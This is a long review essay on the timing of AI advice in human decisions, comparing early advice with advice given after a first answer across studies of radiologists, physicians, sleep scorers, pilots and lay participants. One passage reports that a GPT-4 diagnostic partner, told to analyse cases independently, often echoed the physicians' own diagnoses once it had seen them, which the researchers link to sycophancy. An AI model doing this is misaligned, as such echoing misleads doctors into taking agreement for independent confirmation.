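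Time pressure seems to make people stick with whichever answer came first. The trauma researchers cite an experiment by Charvi Rastogi and colleagues in which people who saw the AI's prediction at the outset moved further away from its mistakes when they had more time. In another experiment, by Shiye Cao and colleagues, people who answered first were more willing to adopt the AI's answer when they had more time. A rushed person may therefore stick with the AI's mistake if the advice comes early and with their own if it comes late.

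*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that pathologists were reluctant to accept an AI's suggestion that contradicted their first assessment, whether or not the suggestion was right. Time pressure appeared to worsen automation bias, the tendency to follow a computer's wrong output. The pathologists' performance fell more under pressure than the lack of time alone would explain.

### What a full first pass costs

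In longer tasks, answering independently before seeing the AI's output can add considerable time. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, eight professional sleep scorers looked for brief awakenings in recordings covering about three hours of sleep. When the AI marked suspected awakenings from the start, they took a median of 18 minutes, or 36 if it also explained its marks. When they scored the recording alone and then used the AI to check their work, they took 38 minutes, or 66 with explanations. By contrast, veterinary radiologists who answered first took about as long overall as those who saw the AI's findings immediately.

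The sleep scorers had to go through the whole recording twice, which a better interface could partly avoid by taking them straight to the disagreements. But early advice saved some of the time by letting scorers leave parts of the recording unexamined. One scorer finished in five minutes by examining only the moments the AI had marked, and still did better than all the others in that session because the AI happened to perform well on that recording. This scorer would have missed anything the AI missed.

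Decisions can also take longer when the AI gives no recommendation. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), participants took 48.5 seconds per decision when the AI helped them test their own hypotheses and 28.9 seconds when it recommended an answer, with no significant difference in overall accuracy. In Le and colleagues' house-price experiment, people who saw only evidence took no longer than the others, so the extra time probably depends on how much people have to ask for and read.

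### An experiment that would settle the point

To isolate the effect of timing, researchers would have to give every pilot the same information before the emergency and vary only when the recommendation appears. All crews would have the plain airport table from take-off, and a randomly chosen half would also have the coloured hints. Within each half, one group would see a recommendation when the emergency began, another would see it after naming a provisional airport, and a third would never see one. Crews of two would be more realistic than single pilots.

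Each crew would face several emergencies in random order. In most of them the AI would be right, including some in which crews without AI often choose badly. In the others it would be wrong for different reasons, such as traffic, a closed runway or an outdated weather report, so pilots couldn't learn to look for one fault. Half of the emergencies would begin with a task like securing an engine, to see whether a prepared plan survives an interruption.

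The researchers would time each decision from the start of the emergency to the final choice, including the provisional answer, and also record how much the crew had used the tool beforehand. If an early recommendation narrows what pilots look at, crews who name an airport before seeing the recommendation should notice the AI's omissions about as often as crews without recommendations. If people discount late advice, those same crews should reject more of the AI's good suggestions. If late advice is quick only for people who have prepared, it should take more time after an interruption, when the plan no longer fits.

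Such an experiment would need many more pilots. Suppose recommendations led 75% of crews into a trap when shown at once and 37.5% when shown later, as in the Hanover case. With one trap per crew, researchers would need about 27 crews in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the true figures were 60% and 40%, they would need nearly 100 in each group. Using several traps per crew would reduce the number of crews needed, though a crew that has noticed an AI error will probably be more careful afterward.

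## Does waiting help people reject wrong advice, or make them reject all advice?

In Swaroop and colleagues' puzzle experiment, people under time pressure accepted fewer of the AI's mistakes when its advice came late, yet their scores hardly changed. Overreliance can fall because people get better at recognising bad advice or because they become less willing to follow any advice. For example, a doctor who ignores diagnostic software never abandons a correct diagnosis because of it, but also gets no help from it.

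### How a small rise in rejection cancels the benefit

For a yes-or-no decision on which the AI is right with probability p, the effect of waiting is

change in accuracy = (1 − p) × (fall in overreliance) − p × (rise in underreliance)

Suppose the AI is right in 850 of 1,000 cases, and waiting cuts overreliance, the share of its wrong answers that people accept, by 20 percentage points. People then avoid 30 more of its 150 errors. If they also reject an additional 3.5% of its 850 right answers, they lose about 30 correct decisions, which cancels the gain.

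| AI accuracy | Rise in underreliance that cancels a 20-point fall in overreliance |
|---|---|
| 60% | 13.3 points |
| 75% | 6.7 points |
| 85% | 3.5 points |
| 95% | 1.1 points |
| 99% | 0.2 points |

The case for waiting is weaker when the AI is more accurate, because people have fewer errors to catch and more correct advice they might reject. If the AI is right 95% of the time, a 20-point drop in how often people accept its wrong advice raises overall accuracy by only one point, even if they reject no more of its correct advice. Waiting still helps people who can tell good advice from bad, because they can reject more of the AI's errors without also rejecting more of its correct answers.

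The formula treats accepting a wrong airport and rejecting a right one as equally bad. If accepting a wrong one did five times as much harm, the break-even rise at 95% accuracy would be 5.3 points instead of 1.1. Waiting also helps less when there are more than two possible answers, because a pilot who rejects a wrong airport may pick another wrong one.

The harm from waiting is much harder to detect than the benefit. Suppose waiting cuts overreliance from 60% to 40% for the AI that is right 95% of the time. An experimenter would need about 95 independent judgements of wrong advice in each group to have an 80% chance of finding that fall significant. A rise in underreliance from 5% to 6% would roughly cancel the fall's effect on accuracy, but to have the same chance of detecting it, the experimenter would need about 8,100 independent judgements of right advice in each group. An experiment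 can therefore show a significant fall in overreliance and no significant rise in underreliance even when accuracy has not improved.

### Discrimination and resistance

Raees and Papangelis use a definition of appropriate reliance that has two parts: people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice, and they act on the difference. Psychologists have a standard measure of the first part, from signal detection theory:

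discrimination = z(share of right advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted)

The function z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 16% becomes −1. Someone who accepts right and wrong advice equally often has a discrimination of zero, whether they accept nearly all of it or hardly any.

For example, a person who accepts 84% of right advice and 50% of wrong advice has a discrimination of 1. If waiting makes them warier of all advice, they might accept 69% of right advice and 31% of wrong advice. Their overreliance would fall by 19 points, but their discrimination would still be 1. With an AI that is right 75% of the time, their accuracy would fall from 75.5% to 69%. If they instead accepted 31% of wrong advice but still accepted 84% of right advice, their discrimination would rise to 1.5 and their accuracy to about 80%.

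### Early evidence from defendants and loans

In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2019) compared early and late advice in two large online experiments. In one, 1,156 people estimated the risk that defendants released before trial would be rearrested or miss their court date. In the other, 732 people estimated the risk that borrowers would default. Each person judged 40 cases and earned more for accurate estimates. Some saw an algorithm's estimate with the case, while others first gave their own estimate, then saw the algorithm's and estimated again. The scores below use Noti and Chen's scale, on which 1 is perfect.

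| Estimates | Defendants | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| People without the algorithm | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| People with early advice | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| People with late advice: first estimate | 0.772 | 0.799 |
| People with late advice: final estimate | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Algorithm alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

Late advice gave the best scores of all the designs tested, which included explaining the algorithm's estimate and telling people the outcome after each case. The advantage over early advice was statistically significant but tiny, at 0.03 standard deviations for defendants and 0.05 for loans. It looks larger as a share of the gap between unaided people and the algorithm. For defendants, early advice closed 46% of that gap and late advice closed 60%. For loans, the figures were 68% and 82%.

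Participants' first estimates, made before they saw the algorithm's figure for the case, already accounted for most of the improvement over unaided people. Green and Chen attribute this to participants learning from the algorithm's figures for earlier cases. People who got the advice early may have learned just as much, but their scores can't be used to tell, because they never made an estimate without the algorithm.

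The experiments provided no evidence that people learned when to follow the algorithm by answering first. Among those who received late advice, how far people moved their estimates in response to the algorithm was unrelated to how good the algorithm's estimate was. Participants who rated the algorithm as more accurate had tended to see cases on which it did worse. Across the designs, the groups that most often matched the algorithm's estimate also tended to score best. Late advice may therefore have helped by making people's estimates more like the algorithm's in general.

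Answering first reduced one racial disparity. When people saw the advice early, their departures from the algorithm's risk estimates were more punitive for black defendants than for white ones, by 2.3 percentage points on average. When they saw it late, the gap was 0.6 points. Green and Chen also report that the algorithm influenced judgements of the two groups much less unequally with late advice. That comparison is less reliable, because they measured influence against each person's own first estimate when advice came late, but against other people's average estimate when it came early.

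### Cognitive forcing

Doctors use checklists and diagnostic time-outs to interrupt quick judgements. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied this idea to AI advice under the name cognitive forcing. They suspected that people seldom study an AI's explanations case by case, and instead decide how much to follow the AI based on a general impression of how good it is.

The 199 online participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in each photographed meal and replace it with one that was similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrate. Some designs showed the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. The three forcing designs made people click to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or answer before seeing it. Each participant used two designs, with 12 scored meals for each, and the AI identified the right ingredient in nine of the 12.

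| Choosing the ingredient to remove | No AI | Advice at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing cut overreliance by 16 points (0.36 standard deviations) and more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong (0.66 standard deviations), but overall accuracy hardly changed. When the AI was right, the averages in the table imply that people picked the right ingredient about 72% of the time if the AI appeared at once and about 67% with forcing. Because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, that five-point loss nearly cancelled the gain.

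These figures still suggest that people judged the advice better. Discrimination rose from about 0.2 to 0.5 on the signal detection measure, though both values are rough estimates from rounded averages. Even with forcing, people caught far fewer of the AI's mistakes than they would have avoided by working alone, and their accuracy was well below the AI's 75%.

Later papers, including those by Fogliato and colleagues and Spillner and colleagues, cite this experiment as evidence that answering first reduces overreliance. But Buçinca and colleagues combined the three forcing designs in their main comparison and found no significant differences among them. Their result supports making people pause or take some action before they see advice, but it provides little evidence about whether they need to record an answer.

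Participants found the forcing designs more complex, rating them 2.95 on a five-point scale compared with 2.64 for advice shown at once. They were slightly less keen to use them (3.62 against 3.78) and trusted the AI slightly less (3.72 against 3.91), but neither difference was significant. The dislike is clearer in a correlation, which shows that when the AI was wrong, people did best with the systems they liked and trusted least.

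Buçinca and colleagues found that forcing reduced overreliance most among people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, but these people also trusted the AI less and were less willing to use the system. Overreliance fell from 77% to 57% in the half of participants who scored higher on this trait. In the lower half, it fell from 50% to 37%, which was not significant, and attitudes didn't change significantly. The researchers suggest using forcing only for the few decisions where it is likely to help.

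Other forms of cognitive forcing don't change when the advice appears. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) tested partial explanations, which leave people to work out some of the reasoning, in two experiments. In one, 264 participants looked for the shortest path through a network, and in the other, 210 corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance on the AI's wrong suggestions, even though the suggestions appeared with the task.

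### Nineteen radiologists and 40 X-rays

The participants in those experiments were lay people doing unfamiliar tasks. Fogliato and colleagues tested veterinary radiologists on work they do every day. Nineteen radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars, with a median of nine years' experience, read 40 X-rays of dogs. For each image, they said which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven saw the AI's results with the image. The other eight recorded all their answers, clicked a button to see the AI's results and could then revise.

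The AI gave each finding a confidence score and used a red triangle to mark those scoring at least 60%. The researchers counted a finding as present if at least half of the 10 to 13 radiologists who had read the image earlier had reported it. They deliberately chose many images on which those radiologists had disagreed.

Early readers reported 71% of the findings that the AI had flagged, and late readers reported 65%. Early readers' final answers matched the AI's on 91% of all findings, and late readers' matched on 89%. Both differences were significant by the researchers' standard, a one-sided test at the 10% level, but only the difference in matching answers would be significant at the usual 5% level.

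The clearest evidence of anchoring comes from findings close to the 60% threshold, where the AI's confidence was almost the same on both sides but only findings above it had a triangle. Early readers reported 20% of the findings just below the threshold and 48% of those just above it. Late readers reported 25% and 40%. In the researchers' statistical model, which used all the confidence scores, the jump at the threshold was 24 percentage points with early advice and 11 with late advice. Late readers hardly changed their answers after seeing the triangles, so most of their smaller jump must come from differences in the findings themselves, or from chance.

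After seeing the AI's results, the late readers revised 70 of their 10,560 answers. They changed about 5% of the answers that had differed from the AI's. In 47 of the 70 revisions, they added a finding that the AI had flagged, and in 18 they withdrew one that it hadn't. The published figures imply that late readers had reported about 61% of the flagged findings before they saw any flags. If early readers would have reported the same share without help, early advice raised it by about ten percentage points and late advice by about four.

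#### Accuracy when the AI was right and when it was wrong

Overall accuracy was 91% for early readers, 90% for late readers and 94% for the AI alone. Only 7% of the possible findings were present, so a reader who left every answer at the default of "no" would have been 93% accurate. Fogliato and colleagues therefore looked separately at the findings on which they expected radiologists to agree most, where the majority verdict is most reliable.

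| Findings with the most reliable truth | Early advice | Late advice |
|---|---|---|
| AI right: accuracy | 96% | 94% |
| – present findings missed | 11% | 8% |
| – absent findings reported | 4% | 6% |
| AI wrong: accuracy | 62% | 66% |
| – present findings missed | 27% | 25% |
| – absent findings reported | 41% | 36% |

Each answer was either yes or no, so the formula applies. Late advice lowered overreliance from 38% to 34% and raised underreliance from 4% to 6%. At those rates, late advice would improve accuracy only if the AI was right less than about two-thirds of the time. This AI was right 95% of the time on the most serious findings, and at that level late advice would lower readers' accuracy by 1.7 percentage points.

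Discrimination was almost the same in the two groups, at about 2.1 with early advice and 2.0 with late advice. Readers who got late advice seem to have been a little more resistant to advice in general. But the four-point gap in accuracy when the advice was wrong could easily be chance, because the standard errors of the two figures were 2 and 4 points. The researchers had also estimated beforehand that they had only about a 60% chance of detecting the anchoring effect they expected.

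Radiologists in the late group were also no better at choosing when to disagree with the AI. Overall accuracy and the rate of agreement together suggest that the AI was right in about two-thirds of the disagreements that remained at the end, in both groups. An individual radiologist may be right when most colleagues are wrong, especially about the more vaguely defined findings.

#### When readers asked for help

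Seeing the advice early rather than late made little difference for flagged findings that needed immediate care. Early readers reported 67% of them and late readers 65%. For other flagged findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. The difference was also larger for findings on which radiologists often disagree (73% and 64%) than for clear ones, where it was close to zero. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that readers put more effort into the critical findings and so paid less attention to the flags. They added these comparisons after seeing the main results.

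Readers could also say that they would ask a colleague for a second opinion. When they reported a critical finding that the AI had not flagged, readers who saw the AI's advice early would have asked in 22% of cases, and those who saw it late in 9%. This counts against the argument that late advice preserves useful disagreement, since a disagreement helps only if it prompts someone to look again. But readers differed greatly in how often they asked, and some never did.

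The two groups took about the same time per image (a median of 152 seconds with early advice and 139 with late advice, and averages of 189 and 191). But those who got late advice rated the AI much lower for speeding up their work (2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.2). They found its help useful on 17% of images, compared with 36% for the early group. This gap grew from less than 10 percentage points on the first five images to 30 on the last five, although with so few readers the overall difference was not significant.

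The radiologists had one image for each dog and no medical history, and they knew their decisions would not affect any animal. In practice, they might check the AI's results more carefully or have less time to do so.

### An experiment in which overreliance rose

Spillner and colleagues tested whether answering first reduces overreliance, and found the opposite. In their experiment on student dropout, the AI was right about 11 of the 15 students, and the researchers had chosen its errors at random beforehand. About half the participants answered before seeing its prediction, and within each group about half also saw the three facts that best supported the prediction.

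Participants' first answers were right 67% of the time. The final answers of all participants were right 73% of the time, the same as the AI's. Their accuracy and agreement rate imply that, across both groups, people accepted about half of the wrong advice. The odds of accepting wrong advice were about 1.6 times as high for those who answered before seeing the advice (p = 0.001), a difference of about 11 percentage points at an acceptance rate near one half.

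The paper's abstract reports only "no evidence" that answering first reduces overreliance, which is milder than its results. Overall agreement with the AI rose much less (p = 0.06). By a rough calculation, nearly all the extra agreement was with wrong advice. If so, people who answered first became worse at telling good advice from bad.

That conclusion depends on four wrong predictions, the same four for every participant, and four other student records might have produced a different result. The statistical analysis allowed for some students being harder to judge than others, but not for the effect of answering first varying from student to student. Participants also received a flat fee of £3, so they had no financial reason to take care.

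Spillner and colleagues had expected careless participants to stick with their first answers. They suggest that people who had already spent time on a case were instead more open to the AI's view. Alternatively, being asked the same question again may make people suspect that their first answer was wrong. Either explanation conflicts with egocentric discounting. But these participants kept most of the first answers that the AI contradicted, so they may have discounted the advice overall and still followed it when they shouldn't have.

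People who saw an explanation also trusted the AI more if they had answered first (3.34 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.09). Without an explanation, timing made little difference. Reported trust was only weakly related to how often people followed the AI. The researchers propose using the two-step procedure during development, to learn where people's judgement differs from the AI's, and showing advice early in the finished system.

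### Two experiments on deepfakes

Other researchers have found no effect of timing. *Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations* (2025) describes a large online experiment in which people tried to recognise deepfakes (AI-generated fake media). AI advice improved their performance, but it made no difference whether the advice came with the material or after a first judgement. Fogliato and colleagues mention an earlier experiment by Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton, in which lay participants showed no anchoring and performed no differently whether the advice came early or late.

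People can perform equally well while treating advice differently. As the formula shows, a large fall in overreliance and a small rise in underreliance can produce the same accuracy. The deepfake researchers' model suggests that people's willingness to agree depended on their trust in the AI, which they updated according to what they expected it could do. This trust changes how readily someone follows the AI in general, but doesn't help them identify which of its answers are wrong.

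A laboratory experiment at the University of Osaka tested late advice but did not compare it with early advice. In *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, Fu and Hanaki (2024) asked 87 students to estimate how much of each of 30 Japanese news articles a human had written. Everyone answered first, then saw an estimate from either ChatGPT or another student and answered again. A follow-up experiment changed when participants filled in a questionnaire, but the advice still came after the first answer.

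Students relied more on ChatGPT than on other students. On a scale where 100% means a perfect estimate, students who received ChatGPT's advice averaged 70.3% before seeing it and 73.4% after, while ChatGPT's own estimates averaged 72.1%. The students could improve on both their first estimates and ChatGPT's because the answers were numbers, so averaging could cancel some of the errors, as with Yaniv's Suez Canal question. A radiologist who disagrees with the AI about whether a finding is present can't average the two answers. Late advice may therefore be easier to use for estimates than for yes-or-no decisions, which may partly explain why it did well in Green and Chen's experiments.

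### Why the results differ

The AI's accuracy can't explain why overreliance fell in the meal experiment and rose in the student one, since the AI was right in 75% of cases in the first and 73% in the second. Both experiments also used lay participants online. Explanations are an unlikely cause too. The meal experiment compared forcing with advice that came with explanations, but in the student experiment overreliance rose whether or not people saw explanations.

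A more likely cause is how easily people could spot the AI's mistakes. In the meal experiment, the AI failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, which was clearly visible in the photograph. Almost half of the people without AI found it, so anyone who examined the photograph before seeing the suggestion had a good chance of noticing the mistake. The students' records were harder to interpret because participants had to weigh grades, debts and family background. The records contained the necessary clues, since ordinary machine-learning models can predict the outcomes with more than 95% accuracy, but examining them before seeing the suggestion is of little use to someone who doesn't know which clues matter.

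The number of possible answers may also have mattered. In the meal experiment, people chose from about ten ingredients, so someone who made a mistake alone would often make a different one from the AI. With only two answers, if a person and the AI are both wrong about a student, they give the same answer, which Spillner and colleagues' measure counts as overreliance. This makes overreliance harder to reduce in a yes-or-no task, although it doesn't explain why overreliance would rise.

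Expertise probably affects how much late advice people use. The radiologists changed about 5% of the answers that the AI contradicted. Lay participants changed 35% in the student experiment and 44% when Kokje and colleagues showed them advice only when it disagreed with their answer. Experts may have better reasons for their first answers, or may be more attached to them. The number of findings on each image may also have discouraged the radiologists from revising any. But late advice can still help experts. Physicians in an experiment by Yin and colleagues, which Fu and Hanaki cite, did best when AI advice followed an initial diagnosis.

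More thinking beforehand can also create new mistakes. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) tested a procedure in which people worked through a complex task in steps and could check the AI's answer to each one. The procedure helped with hard tasks when the AI's advice was misleading, but people who made a mistake in one of the steps could end up rejecting good advice. It can therefore make people better at telling good advice from bad if they get the steps right and worse if they don't, so the average result depends on how many of each are in the study.

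### How to separate discrimination from resistance

An experiment to test whether waiting helps people reject wrong advice or makes them reject all advice would, for every case, show right advice to half the participants and wrong advice to the other half. Then, if people rejected wrong advice more often than right advice, it could not be because the cases with wrong advice were easier to judge. Each person would also need to see more than the three or four errors typical of these experiments, since with three errors a person's measured overreliance can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%.

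Some weeks earlier, all participants would judge the same cases without AI. This would provide a first answer even from those who later received early advice, without making them commit to one just before seeing it. In both groups, the researchers could then count the four outcomes that *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* distinguishes: keeping a right answer or giving it up for wrong advice, and keeping a wrong answer or giving it up for right advice. Some people would change their minds between sessions anyway, so another group would judge the cases twice without advice. That group would also show how much of the benefit of a two-step procedure comes from looking at a case again.

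An experiment could show one group the AI's advice with the case and have a second group record an answer before seeing the advice. A third group would wait as long as the second before seeing the advice, but wouldn't have to answer. If the third group judged the advice as well as the second, designers could give people time to think without making them record an answer.

Within each group, the researchers would vary how often the AI was right, for example 60%, 75% or 95% of the time, and compare responses to the same set of cases. People who were just resisting advice would reject more of it, whether right or wrong, and their ability to tell the two apart would stay the same, whereas people whose judgement had improved would reject more wrong advice while still accepting most of the right advice. The different displays in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* changed only how readily people followed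 advice.

Before each final decision, participants would also say how likely they thought the AI was to be right. Someone may notice a mistake and still accept the advice because overruling the system takes effort or could bring blame. Recording an earlier answer might help that person resist the pressure, but so might making the AI easier to overrule. People who don't notice the mistake need more information about the case or more skill in judging it.

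## Does waiting improve professional diagnosis?

Doctors know far more about their cases than most participants in those experiments knew about student records or photographs of meals. If answering first helps anyone, it should help people whose first answers are usually useful.

### Physicians who thought aloud

*Designing AI-Based Work Processes* (Yin, Ngiam and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest result for late advice. Physicians made diagnoses without AI, with the AI's advice alongside the clinical information, or with advice only after an initial diagnosis. They were most accurate and best calibrated when the advice came late, and least accurate and worst calibrated without AI. Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. A doctor who is 90% sure of each of 100 diagnoses but gets only 70 right is badly calibrated, and will probably order too few further tests.

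Five years earlier, in *Work Design in Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2020), three of the four researchers, Yin, Ngiam and Teo, had planned an experiment on when physicians should receive AI advice, drawing on research into advice between people. That research is also the main support for early advice, so a reader of Yaniv would not have predicted the later result.

The physicians said what they were thinking as they worked. Researchers using this method typically transcribe the recordings, split them into short statements and classify each one, for example as reading a laboratory value, proposing a disease or questioning the AI's reasoning. They can then compare how people in each condition reached their diagnoses.

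From these analyses, Yin and colleagues conclude that physicians who received advice late used the clinical information more fully and engaged more actively with the AI's reasons than those who received it early. The late-advice group was also better at telling right advice from wrong, and gained more from good advice that contradicted their first diagnosis, where egocentric discounting would be expected to do the most harm.

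Suppose a doctor has diagnosed pneumonia from a cough and a fever, and the AI then suggests a blood clot in the lung because the patient's leg is swollen. The doctor already knows that pneumonia explains the cough and fever, and can see that it doesn't explain the swollen leg. A doctor who saw the AI's answer first might notice the leg, agree and never weigh the fever.

The recordings support this account but don't prove it. The researchers controlled when the advice appeared, but not how thoroughly each physician read the case. Physicians who received late advice also had a chance to revisit a case they had already diagnosed, and a second look may help even without AI. Talking aloud could itself be a form of cognitive forcing, since it is hard to accept an answer without thinking while explaining one's thoughts. Doctors in a clinic work silently, so the advantage of late advice could be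 larger or smaller there.

The abstract of *Designing AI-Based Work Processes* ranks the three conditions but gives no effect sizes, and a statistically significant difference can still be too small to matter to patients. The effect may also depend on the case, as it did for the physiatrists. Answering first helped them in cases of medium difficulty but could hurt in difficult ones.

Engaging with an AI's reasons is risky when they are persuasive but wrong. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered 70.8% of questions correctly on their own and 82.6% with a language model. When they were wrong and the model was right, they adopted its answer 64% of the time. But they also gave up a correct answer 35% of the time when the model was wrong.

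| | Model's answer had no supporting citation | Model's answer had one |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, model right: adopted the model's answer | 34% | 77% |
| Physician right, model wrong: kept own answer | 92% | 35% |

When answers came with citations, physicians switched from wrong to right 43 percentage points more often, and from right to wrong 57 points more often. At those rates, citations improve accuracy only if cases where the model is right and the physician is wrong outnumber the reverse by more than about four to three. Answers with citations may have differed from the rest in other ways, but the figures show that a physician can easily give up a right answer.

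### A language model that goes first or second

A randomised trial with a language model provides some evidence for giving advice early. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against them, chose a final diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps. Other doctors graded the answers on a 19-point scale without knowing which group each answer came from.

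The researchers instructed GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, to act as a diagnostic partner. The 27 physicians in the AI-first group pasted in the case and could read the system's five ranked diagnoses and seven next steps before answering. The 43 in the AI-second group answered first, and could use Google or medical reference sites to do so. They then pasted in the case and their answers. The system gave its own analysis and a table that compared the two sets of diagnoses and criticised each, and the physicians kept or revised their answers. Both groups could also discuss the case with the system.

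| | Average score | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians without AI | 75% | – |
| AI first | 85% | 631 seconds |
| AI second | 82% | 688 seconds |
| AI alone | 87% | – |

The AI-first and AI-second groups both did better than physicians without AI. The three-point difference between the two groups was not significant (p = 0.22), and the 95% interval runs from 1.7 points in favour of AI second to 7.6 in favour of AI first. The researchers planned the trial to detect a difference of ten points, so it could easily have missed a smaller one.

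The final diagnosis and the next steps matter most to a patient, and on these the AI-first group scored 8.9% higher than the AI-second group (p = 0.026). The groups hardly differed in how well they gave evidence for and against each diagnosis. But Everett and colleagues compared the scores for final diagnoses and next steps with a simple test that treats four cases from one doctor as if they came from four doctors, which usually makes a result look more certain than it is. The AI-first group could also choose its three next steps from the system's seven before writing anything, while the AI-second group had to replace steps it had already written.

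Physicians in the AI-second group used the advice. Their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases after they saw the system's analysis and fell in 8%. Fogliato and colleagues' veterinary radiologists, by contrast, rarely revised their answers. Some of the physicians' improvement may come from returning to the case, since the trial had no comparison group that revised its answers without AI. The 75% for physicians without AI is the average of the AI-second group's first answers.

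The AI-first group was 57 seconds faster per case, but the difference was not statistically significant. Six physicians in the AI-second group did not always follow the instructions. For example, some pasted in the case without their own answers. When the researchers excluded these six, the difference grew to 92 seconds and became significant. But excluding people from only one group makes the comparison less fair, because physicians who skip a step may also differ in other ways.

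#### When the AI has seen the doctor's answer

The AI-second group may have received worse advice as well as later advice. The system was instructed to analyse each case before considering the physician's answers, but it didn't always do so. The journal version, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), reports a check on 58 cases. The system's supposedly independent list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when the physician had pasted in their answers, but in only 3% for the same patients when the system had not seen any answers. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

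A physician could easily mistake this echo for confirmation. The researchers connect it with sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users. The trial therefore compared an independent early opinion with a late one that partly repeated the physician's own, so it may underestimate how much late advice could help. The remedy is to have the system write its analysis before the physician submits anything and show it only afterward. Software that marks suspicious spots on a scan doesn't have this problem if it never receives the radiologist's answer.

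*Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI system on 82 difficult cases of hormonal disease. The system worked from the case alone, and its preferred diagnosis was right in 57% of cases. Junior specialists without AI were right in 35% on average and residents in 23%. Five junior specialists then saw the AI's output and diagnosed the cases again, while three other junior specialists and three residents had the output from the start.

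| | Preferred diagnosis right | Only the AI or only the physician right |
|---|---|---|
| AI after a first diagnosis (5 people) | 48–56% | 6–15% |
| AI from the start (6 people) | 45–62% | 12–37% |

Accuracy was similar, but the physicians who answered first gave final answers closer to the AI's than those who saw its advice early, the reverse of what anchoring predicts. Perhaps a doctor whose answer openly contradicts the AI's has to choose between the two, while a doctor who has the AI's ideas from the start can work some of them into their own analysis. However, the groups were very small, and half of those given early advice were residents.

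If the pattern holds, answering first keeps a doctor's opinion independent only until the AI's answer appears, and the doctor's final opinion adds little to the AI's. A hospital that wants two independent opinions therefore has to record the doctor's first answer and give it some weight, as Berger and colleagues' rule does.

### Event counts in sleep recordings

The eight sleep scorers in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* counted brief awakenings, or arousals, more accurately when they used the AI as a final check, although most preferred to have it from the start. Doctors use the number of arousals per hour to diagnose sleep disorders.

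A scorer who misses ten arousals and marks ten that never happened still gets the right total, so the researchers also measured whether each mark was in the right place. On that measure, scorers did about 30% better when they made a final check with an AI that explained its marks than when they had help from an AI that gave no reasons.

The AI's threshold may help explain the better counts. The researchers chose it mainly to avoid missing arousals, and accepted more false marks in return. Scorers who start with the AI's marks have to delete the false ones, and any they leave in raise the total. Scorers who have already marked the recording themselves can instead consider why they didn't make each extra mark.

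The scoring also favoured the AI in the comparison where people with AI outperformed unaided experts, because the researchers judged everyone against the clinical standard they had used to train it. Moving closer to the AI would then raise a scorer's result even if the standard only reflected one clinic's habits. This affects the comparison with unaided scorers more than the comparison between early and late help, but it would affect both if late help moved scorers closer to the AI, as in Huang and colleagues' experiment.

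### Second reading in radiology

Radiologists have had to choose between early and late advice for decades, because software that marks suspicious spots on scans is much older than today's AI. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging* (Gleeson, Revel and colleagues, 2023), a statement from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, distinguishes three ways of using such software. The reading times in the table come from *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on the Radiologists’ Assessment* (Ewals, van der Wulp and colleagues, 2023), a review of 17 studies of lung nodules, small spots on the lung that are sometimes cancer.

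| Use | What the radiologist does | Reading time compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Second reader | Reads the whole scan, then looks at the software's findings | 11–26% longer |
| Concurrent reader | Reads the scan with the findings on display | 11–30% shorter |
| First reader | Checks only what the software has found | – |

According to Gleeson and colleagues, most commercial programs in 2023 had been validated as second or concurrent readers, and none was licensed as a first reader. Fujioka, Tsukada and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of Breast Cancer Diagnosis in Japan with AI and Ultrasonography*, write that many approved products are second readers. Second reading is the cautious choice because, if radiologists only add findings after seeing the software's marks, they can't miss a nodule they would have reported alone.

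Two of the studies that Ewals and colleagues reviewed directly compared second reading with concurrent reading. Sensitivity, the share of real nodules that radiologists find, was about two percentage points higher with second reading. Suppose an unaided radiologist needs ten minutes per scan, second reading adds 20% and concurrent reading saves 20%. Over 100 scans with one nodule each, a radiologist using second reading would spend 400 more minutes than one using concurrent reading and find about two more nodules, or one for every 200 extra minutes.

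Most nodules are harmless. Ewals and colleagues cite a large screening trial in which 96.4% of positive results were benign. If the same were true of the extra nodules, second reading would take more than 90 additional hours to find one more cancer. If scans are waiting, a concurrent reader could use that time to read 50% more of them per hour. The case for second reading is stronger if a department has time to spare or if missing a cancer is much worse than a delay.

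Radiologists could also gain sensitivity by accepting more of the software's marks, right or wrong. In most studies that counted false findings, radiologists made more of them with AI than without it. All 17 studies had a high risk of bias in at least one respect. In some, the people who decided which nodules were real could see the AI's results, which makes the AI and anyone who follows it look more accurate.

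Gleeson and colleagues report that many radiologists regard the second pass as a "time-thief", because experienced readers find most nodules anyway and must then sort through false marks. But they consider automated detection essential in lung cancer screening, where the aim is to find as many nodules as possible. Ewals and colleagues think concurrent reading is much more practical for radiologists with full schedules.

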